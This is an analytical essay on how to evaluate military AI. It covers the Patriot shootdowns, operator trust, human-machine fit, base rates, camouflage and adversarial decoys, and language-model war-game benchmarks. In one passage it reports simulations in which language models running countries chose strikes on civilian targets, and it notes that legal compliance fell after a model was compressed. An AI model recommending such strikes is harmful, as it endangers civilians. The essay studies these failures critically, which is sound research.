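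The analogy with the body count works much less well for a tested classifier. American units reported the body count themselves and had an incentive to inflate it, whereas evaluators compare a classifier's answers with known correct ones. A manufacturer that tests its own product does have an incentive to inflate the results. The body count was also a proxy for progress in the war, but the share of launchers that a classifier finds directly measures how well it finds launchers, whether or not finding them wins wars. The analogy becomes relevant again if a headquarters starts to judge itself by how many targets its software produces, or treats a correct label as a sufficient reason to strike.

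Gallitelli calls metrics indispensable for working out what forces a task needs. The lesson from Vietnam is about choosing a number and remembering what it leaves out. That lesson supports teaching commanders what a plan's score omits, but it gives little reason to teach an imagery analyst how snow affects the algorithm.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best historical evidence for teaching operators how an algorithm fails comes from Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, tells its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The contractor adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower,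 among ordinary aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

Before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, studies indicated that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The Army at first told units not to use this mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed it to hit Iraqi Scud missiles in time. Near misses with friendly aircraft were reported, but the Army was very pleased with the system. Operational tests after the war produced some of the same kinds of incident that later occurred in Iraq. Hawley had warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but the Army shortened the training, put less experienced people in the crews and, according to Hawley, took the position that crews should trust the system without question.

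During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the television reporter Robert Riggs was embedded with a Patriot battery. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), he recalls that operators saw incoming ballistic missiles on their screens that sometimes did not exist and sometimes were American aircraft. At least some crews therefore knew that the system made mistakes and wondered which targets were real.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically,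 but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without the crew being warned. The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad, because programmers had based them on the many types worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not how to recognise a false alarm. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a full picture of the air traffic. In a written statement to the UK Parliament (2004), a minister stressed that there was no single cause.

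After this, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Then interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor destroyed a nearby US Navy F-18. Hawley thinks the tactical director either didn't know the order would lead to a launch or forgot under pressure.

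The US Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking, according to Hawley. It also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had taught them. He concluded that crews must accept that the system can be wrong and learn when to trust it and when to check it by practising on difficult cases.

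A performance figure would not have helped much. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, which implies a precision of at most 82 per cent. A crew that knew this would still have had no way to tell which alerts were false. Knowing that a descending aircraft could look like an anti-radiation missile might have helped the first crew, because it would have given them a reason to wait. The British inquiry judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

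Others blame procurement and design. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the Patriot shootdowns as an example of accidents that originate in how armed forces buy and develop software. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, argues more generally that brittle and opaque systems are a design problem, not an operator problem, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The British inquiry partly supports this view, since narrower criteria would probably have prevented the false alarm whatever the crew knew. But ARI's certification is partly meant to identify the conditions in which a system is most likely to fail, and operators still need to be told about any that engineers can't remove.

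The Army has since accepted that Patriot is not always right, and it teaches trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occur in tests, particularly when events depart from the script. He partly blames training that is still too short, but he also doubts whether people can reliably supervise a system that hardly ever requires them to intervene. The shootdowns are good evidence that teaching crews to trust a system without question is dangerous, but weaker evidence that teaching them its limits would be enough.

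### The danger of too little trust

The main objection to teaching operators about an algorithm's flaws is that they may start to reject its good advice. Holland Michel cites research in which a run of errors, or even a single one, made people more likely to disregard a system that was still usually right. This could lead to civilian as well as military deaths. For example, an operator who has seen several false warnings of people near a target might ignore a correct one.

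The Patriot story also includes an example of this. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to obtain permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm in the end, because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

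Advocates reply that people overreact when they know that a system fails but don't know in which situations. Hawley warns against too little trust as well as too much, and wants crews to learn when to trust the system and when not to. Gallitelli similarly expects that commanders who can't question an AI system's output will either rely on it too much or reject it outright.

The launcher test from earlier shows how much the difference could matter. An operator who had heard only that the classifier was unreliable, and rejected 50 of its alerts more or less at random, would raise the total number of errors from 100 to about 140. An operator who knew that long loads under tarpaulins confuse the classifier would instead reject the 50 alerts that fit this description. If 40 of them were lorries and ten were launchers, the total would fall to 70.

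The reply is convincing if operators can be this selective, which experiments would have to test. Holland Michel notes that training has only a limited effect on some deeply rooted biases. Operators may also know about a limitation and fail to act on it. Air-defence crews shot down airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. According to Holland Michel, the crews probably knew that their systems didn't receive data from air traffic control, but apparently still believed they were firing at a hostile military aircraft.

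## The case for judging the human and the machine as one system

People who hold the third position want to assess the human and the machine as one system, including the screens, the procedures and the time available, because a model that scores well and an operator who knows its limits can still make bad decisions together. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had problems with its software, training and communications, and a score for any one of them would have been a poor guide to how the whole battery would perform.

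Pfaff (2026) gives the fullest statement of this view in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College. Pfaff, a retired Army colonel trained in philosophy, starts from the idea that thinking is often spread across people and their tools. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads but can with pencil and paper, so the ability belongs to the person and the paper together. AI moves more of this shared work to the machine. In the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, 20 people using AI now do fire-support work that took far more people during the Iraq War. Staff with such tools spend less time assembling a picture of the battlefield and more time deciding what it means.

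### Outputs that nobody can check

In *Trusting AI*, Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) had studied the same corps when it used AI mainly to find objects in images. They advised commanders to watch how the software performed in similar conditions and use that to decide how much control to give it.

Pfaff still accepts this approach for classifiers, but argues that it breaks down for plans and forecasts:

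1. When software labels an object as a tank, an operator can check the sensor data, and engineers can retrain the software if it was wrong. The record that builds up is a reason to trust the next label in similar conditions.
2. Nobody can check a plan, or an assessment of what the enemy intends, in this way before acting on it.
3. The outcome may not settle the matter either. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious pattern, as with a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.
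4. A record of successes and failures therefore can't justify trust in plans as it does in labels.

Pfaff gives the example of Ulysses Grant, the American Civil War general who left his supply lines behind, crossed the Mississippi with no protected line of retreat, and captured Vicksburg. Pfaff acknowledges that this may have been a gamble under political pressure rather than brilliant reasoning, and the victory alone isn't enough to tell which it was.

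The argument is stronger for plans than for forecasts. A forecast that the enemy will attack by Friday can be checked once Friday has passed. One miss proves little about a forecaster who was 70 per cent confident, but if only 40 out of 100 such forecasts come true, the forecaster is badly calibrated. A record can therefore support trust in specific forecasts that recur often, but it gives much less support for trust in plans, because nobody sees the rejected ones carried out.

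Pfaff also repeats a warning from John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. Suppose software makes ten errors in 100 outputs and an attentive operator catches six, which leaves four. An improved version makes only six errors, but the operator now expects correct answers and catches just one, which leaves five. But if the improved version had made only three errors, it would have been safer even with an operator who caught none. Whether greater reliability is dangerous depends on how much the operator's attention falls, and evaluators can find out only by counting the errors that get past both the software and the operator.

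### Three measures of fit

Pfaff wants to judge these systems by their fit with the operational environment, an idea that comes from biology. A mosquito has very limited senses, but they suit its surroundings well enough for it to survive. An army's combination of people, software and procedures likewise has to suit the war it is fighting. Pfaff proposes three measures:

- Representational fit is how well the system detects, organises and presents the information that matters.
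- Inferential fit is how plausible, coherent and useful its explanations are.
- Adaptive fit, which Pfaff calls "output and adaptability fit", is how good the resulting decisions are and how well the system corrects itself.

The monograph opens with a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. Software flags their spacing as odd because it is too wide for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers suspect that the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They have the software look for signals and supply movements that would fit either explanation, and it also searches earlier reports for precedents. Pfaff later adds that the vehicles may have spread out to avoid detection. This reasoning, from a surprising observation to the most plausible explanation available, is called abduction, and new evidence can always overturn its conclusions.

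Pfaff defines the indicators for each measure in general terms. Applied to the valley, they lead to questions like these.

| Measure | Indicator | Question about the vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Fidelity | Are the positions accurate, current and detailed enough, without clutter? |
| | Efficiency and survivability | Can the unit collect the data without giving away its own position? |
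| | Scalability and flexibility | Can the staff add new sensors and connect the spacing to the wider campaign? |
| | Anomaly and trend detection | How many odd formations does the software flag, and how many flags are false? |
| | Uncertainty representation | Does the display show how unsure the software is? |
| | Intelligibility | Does the display help the staff to form and refine explanations? |
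| Inferential | Plausibility | How well does each explanation account for the evidence? |
| | Coherence | Does it agree with what the staff know about the enemy? |
| | Contextual fit | Does it reflect what is driving the enemy now, or only an old correlation? |
| | Action-guiding value | Does it reduce uncertainty enough for the commander to act? |
| Adaptive | Output quality | Was the decision appropriate, correct and timely? |
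| | Feedback responsiveness | If a drone finds no air defences, does the estimate change? |
| | Reassessment capacity | Does the staff then consider other actions, or other goals? |

Some of these indicators are ordinary performance measures. For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. Other indicators rely on human scoring. To assess plausibility, the staff would list the competing explanations, including that nothing unusual is happening, and weight the evidence. They would then score how well each explanation accounts for the evidence.

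Suppose the staff give each explanation +1 for each piece of evidence it explains, 0 for each piece it leaves unexplained and −1 for each piece that contradicts it. They give double weight to radar signals from a nearby wood.

| | Odd spacing (×1) | Radar signals (×2) | No extra fuel lorries (×1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting air defences | +1 | +1 | 0 | 3 |
| Feint | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
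| Nothing unusual | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Then an officer remembers that this enemy uses decoy transmitters. The staff stop giving the signals double weight and accept that a feint would explain them too. The feint now scores 3 and the air defences 2. The scoring helps the staff find exactly what they need to argue about, but the ranking still depends on what they believe about decoys.

### Knowing a system as one knows a colleague

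Scoring of this kind requires people who can sense when the software's output doesn't suit the situation. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that users can develop this sense even when nobody can trace how the software works. They compare the user to an animal handler, who learns from small cues what the animal is likely to do, or to someone getting to know a new colleague. With experience, the user would learn what the software does well and recognise the signs that it is close to its limits. Explanations from the software can help, but Wood and Rebera don't think they are enough.

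Wood and Rebera's operator can predict the system fairly well without being able to explain it, although people often treat predicting a system and understanding it as the same thing. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) includes both in its definition of a system's transparency, which is its "understandability and predictability". The operator's ability to predict the system is a kind of qualitative understanding, but it comes from practice, and the operator may not be able to put it into words.

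Wood and Rebera also want commanders to apply this judgement when deciding whether to use such a system at all, and their default is not to use one. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload can exhaust. They think a commander should delegate to an opaque system only when she would otherwise run out. In their example, a commander can cope with an enemy's mobilisation but expects to be overwhelmed if a second front opens. She might then let a system launch interceptors at incoming missiles and keep her attention for other decisions. Wood and Rebera imagine a meter of judgement running from 100 to 0, and say that anyone who has delegated tasks should finish the day close to 0, because a higher reading means they delegated too much.

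That rule seems unwise in a war, because it leaves nothing in reserve for an attack at midnight. It also requires the commander to estimate how much judgement she has left when fatigue may already be impairing it. Wood and Rebera address a similar worry, that some users lack the character or self-knowledge to decide well, and reply that superiors should take the decision away from them. But in their example the commander's superiors are as overloaded as she is.

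The default also fits badly with the comparison to an animal handler. Handlers know their animals from working with them often, whereas a commander who uses a system only as a last resort will hardly know it. Regular exercises could provide the practice, but Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, and an operator's feel for the old version could be misleading after an update.

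Wood and Rebera do see an advantage in using the systems rarely, because people then keep their own skills. They concede that they have no sure remedy if one system always takes over the same task. They present practical judgement as an addition to technical safeguards and rules, and say that nobody should deploy a system without a basic understanding of the mistakes it might make. Their position therefore requires some of the teaching that advocates of the second position want.

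### Training the team and the software together

People judge colleagues partly by knowing what mistakes humans tend to make, and this knowledge may not apply to software. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, attribute this to how machine learning works. Training adjusts a mathematical function until it fits a set of examples. The function then answers a new case with whatever those examples make most likely, even if few of them resemble that case.

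In one of their examples, a language model was asked about a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", who says he can't operate on his son. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the right answer to an old riddle, and the model's training text contained many versions of it, so "mother" was the most likely reply to any similar question. A person finds the mistake absurd because the question contains the answer. Newer models may get this question right, but the same mechanism can cause errors wherever an unusual case closely resembles a common one.

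The military equivalent would be a site that matches the pattern of earlier hostile sites but that civilians have since begun to use for supplies. Stadelmann and colleagues also describe a failure in which software that flags sharp departures from the norm never flags a slow change. If the vehicles in the valley had moved a few metres further apart each day, the software might have missed a change that an experienced analyst would have found worrying.

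Small error rates can also add up when one decision depends on many outputs. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right about 95 per cent of individual images but has to examine up to 30 images of each item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 30 images is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because errors often cluster on difficult items. Still, accuracy on single images is a poor guide to how often the final decision will be right.

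Stadelmann and colleagues propose teaching everyone involved the basics of machine learning, then having teams and their software learn from each other, which they call co-learning. A team would train with its own system in a "co-learning lab", such as an urban warfare training centre equipped with cameras and tracking devices. The soldiers would learn when to rely on the system, and engineers would use the recordings to adapt it to them. In one scenario, a sergeant searching for a missing soldier has seconds to decide whether a wounded person is that soldier or the bait in an ambush. The system, already adapted to what she tends to focus on, could show her the information most likely to complement her judgement. She would know in which surroundings it tends to be overconfident. Stadelmann and colleagues also expect this active role to keep people engaged.

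Engineers can already adapt a model between exercises, although Stadelmann and colleagues say that continuous learning in the field still faces open technical problems. But each adapted copy differs from the version that evaluators tested, so the original accuracy figure may no longer apply. Stadelmann and colleagues count it as an advantage that a system adapted to one sergeant would be worthless to an enemy who captured it, but the system might also be less useful to the soldier who takes over when she is wounded.

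### Who scores the fit, and when

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) concedes that nobody can fully assess fit before a force acts, but offers two replies. The first is that fit only has to be good enough, meaning better than the enemy's, just as predators only need to catch enough prey to survive. The second is that staffs can score the indicators again in each decision cycle and watch the trend.

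The comparison with predators offers limited reassurance, because a predator that misses can usually hunt again, but an army may not recover from losing its first battle. Before a war, nobody knows how good the enemy's fit is. A trend in fit scores is also a record of past performance, which Pfaff considers weak evidence about new situations. Pfaff argues that a successful plan may rest on a spurious pattern, but later treats good decisions as clear evidence of good-enough fit. Luck should even out over many cycles, but accuracy figures rely on the same reasoning.

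Pfaff has commanders and staffs do the scoring, so they would be assessing a system that includes themselves. They could easily score themselves too kindly, especially if their careers depended on the result. Pfaff acknowledges but does not resolve a related problem with accountability. Commanders held responsible for everything they should have known may avoid software they can't fully understand, but if they are responsible only for what they could have known, opaque software may become an excuse for human failure.

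Exercises could solve part of this problem, because the officer who plays the enemy knows why the vehicles spread out. Outside evaluators can check whether the staff and their software together found the right explanation, and how quickly, then compare the result with that of a similar staff working without the software. However, an exercise can't show what a real enemy will do.

A test like this is also needed to tell whether people's trust in a system matches its reliability or only reflects their comfort with it. Pfaff wants systems to achieve "cognitive resonance", which Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz define as the match between a system's recommendations and the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. By that definition, software that always proposed what the commander already had in mind would score perfectly. Pfaff warns elsewhere in the monograph that trusting output because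 it agrees with experience can reinforce biases, and judging systems by resonance alone would encourage that kind of trust. Stadelmann and colleagues acknowledge that joint training may make people overconfident, and leave open how to measure whether a team and its software have learned well together.

Familiarity can produce accurate trust when people soon find out whether the software was right. An operator who regularly gets a closer look at the vehicles the software has labelled can learn when it makes mistakes. But a planner who never learns how the rejected plans would have turned out can use the software for years and grow more comfortable with it without getting better at judging its advice. Experience therefore helps least with plans, the outputs for which Pfaff most wants an alternative to past reliability.

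## Whether a tested accuracy figure holds on the battlefield

The three positions disagree first about how well a test result predicts the software's performance in use. People who decide by measured performance need the figure to hold at least roughly in use. Advocates of teaching the limits expect it to fail in ways that operators could learn to recognise. A figure that is correct for the test can still mislead on the battlefield because real targets are rarer, conditions are different, or the enemy is trying to fool the software. The rarity of targets is by far the easiest of these problems to deal with.

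### Rare targets

The launcher test used 500 launchers and 500 lorries. Suppose the same classifier is used on a road carrying 1,000 vehicles, only 20 of them launchers. It still flags 90 per cent of the launchers (18) and 10 per cent of the lorries (98). It classifies 18 launchers and 882 lorries correctly, so its accuracy is still 90 per cent. But only 18 of its 116 alerts are launchers, a precision of 15.5 per cent. An operator who took "90 per cent accurate" to mean that nine alerts in ten are real would greatly overestimate how many are launchers.

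In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2017) explains to American defence officials why developers and operators can disagree about the same machine. In her example, a cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain explosives. It catches 90 of them and raises false alarms on 500 harmless items. Developers are pleased with its sensitivity of 0.90 and false-positive rate of 0.05. Operators see that only 15 per cent of the alarms are real, and may stop paying attention. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain, killing 37 sailors. The radar operator was looking away when the system flashed a warning, and somebody had turned off an audible alarm because its beeping was annoying.

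Cazares proposes sending the 590 suspect items through a second, more expensive scanner. In her example, it raises 108 alarms, of which 88 are real, so precision rises to 81 per cent, but it misses two more threats. The second scanner is this precise partly because explosives make up 15 per cent of what it examines, compared with 1 per cent for the first. The gain would shrink if the same harmless items confused both scanners.

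The Patriot batteries in Iraq faced an extreme version of this problem. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 war. If the software had recognised every attack and mistaken only one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced nine true alerts and 41 false ones. This calculation is only an illustration, since many of those aircraft never came near a Patriot battery.

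A landscape has no fixed number of non-targets, so evaluators of software that searches one often count false alarms per hour or per square kilometre, rather than as a share of non-targets. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, reports that the system was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, searching an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 false detections. Even if the area contained 400 real targets and the software found them all, only one detection in eleven would be right.

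Measurement is still useful, but quoting accuracy alone is a mistake. Anyone who has the sensitivity and the false-positive rate can calculate the precision for any base rate without running a new test. The operator also needs to know how common launchers are on this road, which depends on the war rather than the algorithm. Cazares suggests estimating this base rate from past records and intelligence tips.

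### Changed conditions

That calculation assumes the classifier still catches 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of lorries. Suppose launcher crews start to hide their vehicles under netting and lorry drivers cover their loads against the weather, so that the classifier catches only 50 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of lorries.

| | Original test | Road with 20 launchers | Same road with concealment |
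|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 450 | 18 | 10 |
| False alerts | 50 | 98 | 196 |
| Missed launchers | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Precision | 90% | 15.5% | 4.9% |

Accuracy falls by only about 11 points because most vehicles are lorries, and the classifier still doesn't flag most of those. But it misses half the launchers, and only about one alert in 20 is for a launcher.

The most quoted real case is a US Air Force test of an experimental targeting program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the test in December 2021. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

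The 90 per cent in this story was the program's confidence in its own answers, though people sometimes mistake it for a tested accuracy. Military Times later wrote that the 25 per cent accuracy occurred in "real conditions", although Simpson had described a test. The testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles together, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. It is still good evidence that a confidence score can stay high while accuracy falls sharply, so an operator who relied on the score would have had no warning.

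Maven's best-known accuracy figures date from 2024. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in tests the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the XVIII Airborne Corps. According to Bloomberg, the task was to recognise tanks, and Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Its training images came mostly from deserts. Without the analysts' accuracy in the same snow, we cannot tell how much the gap widened.

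Accuracy has also fallen elsewhere when conditions changed. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In one case, however, Maven detected important context faster than a person. An analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice a shepherd in a video walking towards the site of a planned drone strike. When testers ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second.

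These figures describe versions of the software that developers have since retrained or replaced, so they are poor evidence of what Maven can do now. Recent laboratory tests suggest that the problem remains, at least for models that learn from few images. In one, reported in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines locating a vehicle with naming its type, the detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and foliage lowered the score to 54.1, and netting to 60.4. Multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to defeat several kinds of sensor, lowered it only to 75.4, perhaps because it leaves the vehicle's outline largely intact.

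Most of these pictures were close-ups in which the vehicles remained clearly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, so the scores don't show how well it would find a hidden launcher from the air.

Stein and colleagues then used image-generating software to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. On uncamouflaged vehicles the improved detector scored 87.7, almost the same as before, so a buyer who tested both detectors only on pictures of those vehicles would have had no reason to prefer the improved one.

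Simulated snow produced an even larger difference between models that looked equal. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO, where most of Stein's team also works. It simulated snow by covering pictures of 18 types of vehicle with growing numbers of small grey dots. Its robustness score is a model's average accuracy over all levels of snow, from none to complete cover, divided by the model's accuracy on clear pictures. Multiplying the score by the accuracy on clear pictures therefore gives the average accuracy, shown in the last column.

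| Model | Accuracy on clear pictures | Robustness to snow | Average accuracy over all levels of snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized model, before tuning | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| Same model, after tuning its final stage on military vehicles | 88.0% | 36.0% | 32% |
| Much larger model, without tuning | 88.5% | 71.4% | 63% |

Tuning raised accuracy by 32 points on clear pictures but by almost nothing on average across the snow levels. Someone who had only the clear-weather figure could not tell the tuned model from the much larger one, but the larger model was about twice as accurate on average in snow. The averages include pictures almost completely hidden by the grey dots that represent snow, so they understate how the models would do in a light snowfall. The dots are also a crude imitation of snow, and Van Woerden and colleagues ran each test only once.

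The kind of obstruction affects accuracy as well as the amount. With about 80 per cent of the picture hidden, one model lost 22 points of accuracy when solid bars covered it and 60 points when streaks of simulated rain did. An operator who knew only that the model recognises partly hidden vehicles well might reasonably trust it to identify a vehicle behind a fence, and then trust it in a downpour, where there is much less reason to.

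### An enemy who chooses the errors

An enemy, unlike snow, can adapt to the software. If the classifier on the road misses launchers at random, it will miss two of the 20 on average, and the chance that it misses all 20 is practically zero. But if the enemy finds a disguise that fools the classifier, every crew can use it, and the classifier may miss all 20 launchers. Experiments with edited images in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) suggest that a disguise made for one kind of scene also works in other places of that kind.

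An average can hide such a cluster completely. If one of ten enemy units, each with 20 launchers, has found a disguise that works, the classifier may find all 180 launchers in the other nine units and none of the 20 in this one. Its sensitivity is then 180/200, or 0.90, the same as in the test, but the commander facing the disguised unit gets no warning. The enemy can also save the disguise for the day of an attack, after the software has done well for months and people have come to trust it.

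Clustered errors also weaken the usual safeguard of looking twice. Two looks that each miss one launcher in ten will together miss only one in 100 if the misses are independent, but the second look adds nothing if the same disguise defeats both. A different kind of sensor might help if the disguise doesn't fool it too. An enemy who knows what the software responds to can also cause false alerts by building decoys, so the false-positive rate depends partly on how many decoys the enemy puts out.

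An accuracy rate measured on cases that no opponent influenced is a weak guide to how a system will perform when an opponent is trying to deceive it. Human analysts also fall for disguises and decoys, so this doesn't mean that an unaided analyst would do better. But a force that uses one algorithm everywhere risks making the same mistake everywhere, whereas a hundred analysts would probably not all fall for the same trick.

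### What accuracy means for a language model's advice

Many of the recommendations a language model gives a headquarters have no correct answer to check against, so evaluators have to decide what to count.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests 21 models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations, and measures accuracy and refusals. Accuracy has its ordinary meaning here, but a model that can state the rule protecting hospitals may still propose bombing one.

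Evaluators can instead watch what a model chooses to do. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 for each of three models. Each simulation had six unnamed countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to strikes. The next turn began with a summary of every country's choices. Drinkall set equal numbers of simulations in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

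None of Drinkall's four measures is a share of correct answers:

- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital.
- The dual-use target rate is the same average for targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a port. These strikes may be lawful.
- The mean casualty value is the average number of civilian deaths to expect from a strike of either kind. Drinkall based the estimates on past attacks, and they run from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.
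- The maximum casualty value takes the deadliest such strike in each simulation and averages it over the simulations.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. For civilian strikes per simulation, only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically clear, and the region made little difference. In all three models, the expected deaths per strike rose as the conflict went on, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with a single question would have missed this increase.

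The results also depend heavily on whether one counts actions or simulations. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 actions per simulation. If the countries used all of them, about 1.4 per cent of LLaMA's actions were strikes on civilian targets, so the model would have avoided civilian targets in almost 99 per cent of its actions. Yet it struck civilian targets in two out of three simulations.

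Drinkall doesn't offer the numbers as predictions. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to attack. The models were ordinary commercial versions, now well out of date, and they acted as governments instead of advising an officer who could reject their advice. The benchmark is better evidence that models differ under identical conditions than it is of how often any of them would recommend a war crime to a real headquarters.

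Another option is to score plans against a rubric. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. They also scored compliance with the law of war, using checklists written by military lawyers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.94 in open terrain and 0.80 in cities. Its recommendations complied with the law in 92 per cent of the situations that tested this, compared with 31 per cent for the weakest model, which was small enough to run on a laptop.

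Bad information reduced accuracy more than urban settings did. Claude's overall score of 0.84 fell to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the sentences from each scenario, and to 0.48 when they contradicted 40 per cent of the facts with reports from apparently credible sources. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. When information was missing, they seldom asked for more and often relied on comparing troop numbers. An enemy who planted false reports would create the condition in which the models did worst.

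Compressing a model to run on weaker hardware also changed its behaviour. When Li and colleagues compressed the weakest model by storing its internal numbers less precisely, its legal compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. A score for the full version would therefore have greatly overstated the compliance of the version that fits on a soldier's computer.

Three language models did the marking, and all three were also among the nine models tested, including the one that scored highest. Li and colleagues report that the markers agreed 87 per cent of the time on a sample and that their scores tracked those of human experts. Stronger models have appeared since the tests in early 2026, so the differences between conditions are now more informative than the scores themselves.

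The most favourable results come from DASH-3, a US Air Force experiment in which people and software were given the same planning problems. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. In the preceding experiment, a single adjustment would have raised one program's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, according to Air University's *Air Force Experiments with AI Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

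A gap of 49 points is hard to dismiss, and anyone who prefers human planners should have to explain it. But the gap is between the best software and typical human performance. The test also measured only whether a plan could work when no enemy had a chance to respond to it.

### Testing in more conditions

People who decide by measured performance have a good answer to most of these objections, which is to test in more conditions. If snow halves a model's accuracy, evaluators should test it in snow and publish that figure beside the one for clear weather. Van Woerden and colleagues argue for reporting accuracy across the whole range of obstruction, because a single figure doesn't show whether a model declines gradually or fails suddenly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that finds targets in radar images, lists unfamiliar sensors, partly hidden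 targets and electronic jamming among the conditions that a good system must withstand.

Engineers can also repair some failures quickly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that when Russia invaded Ukraine, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. Staff collected new satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Such retraining can address distribution shift, but the retrained software needs its own tests.

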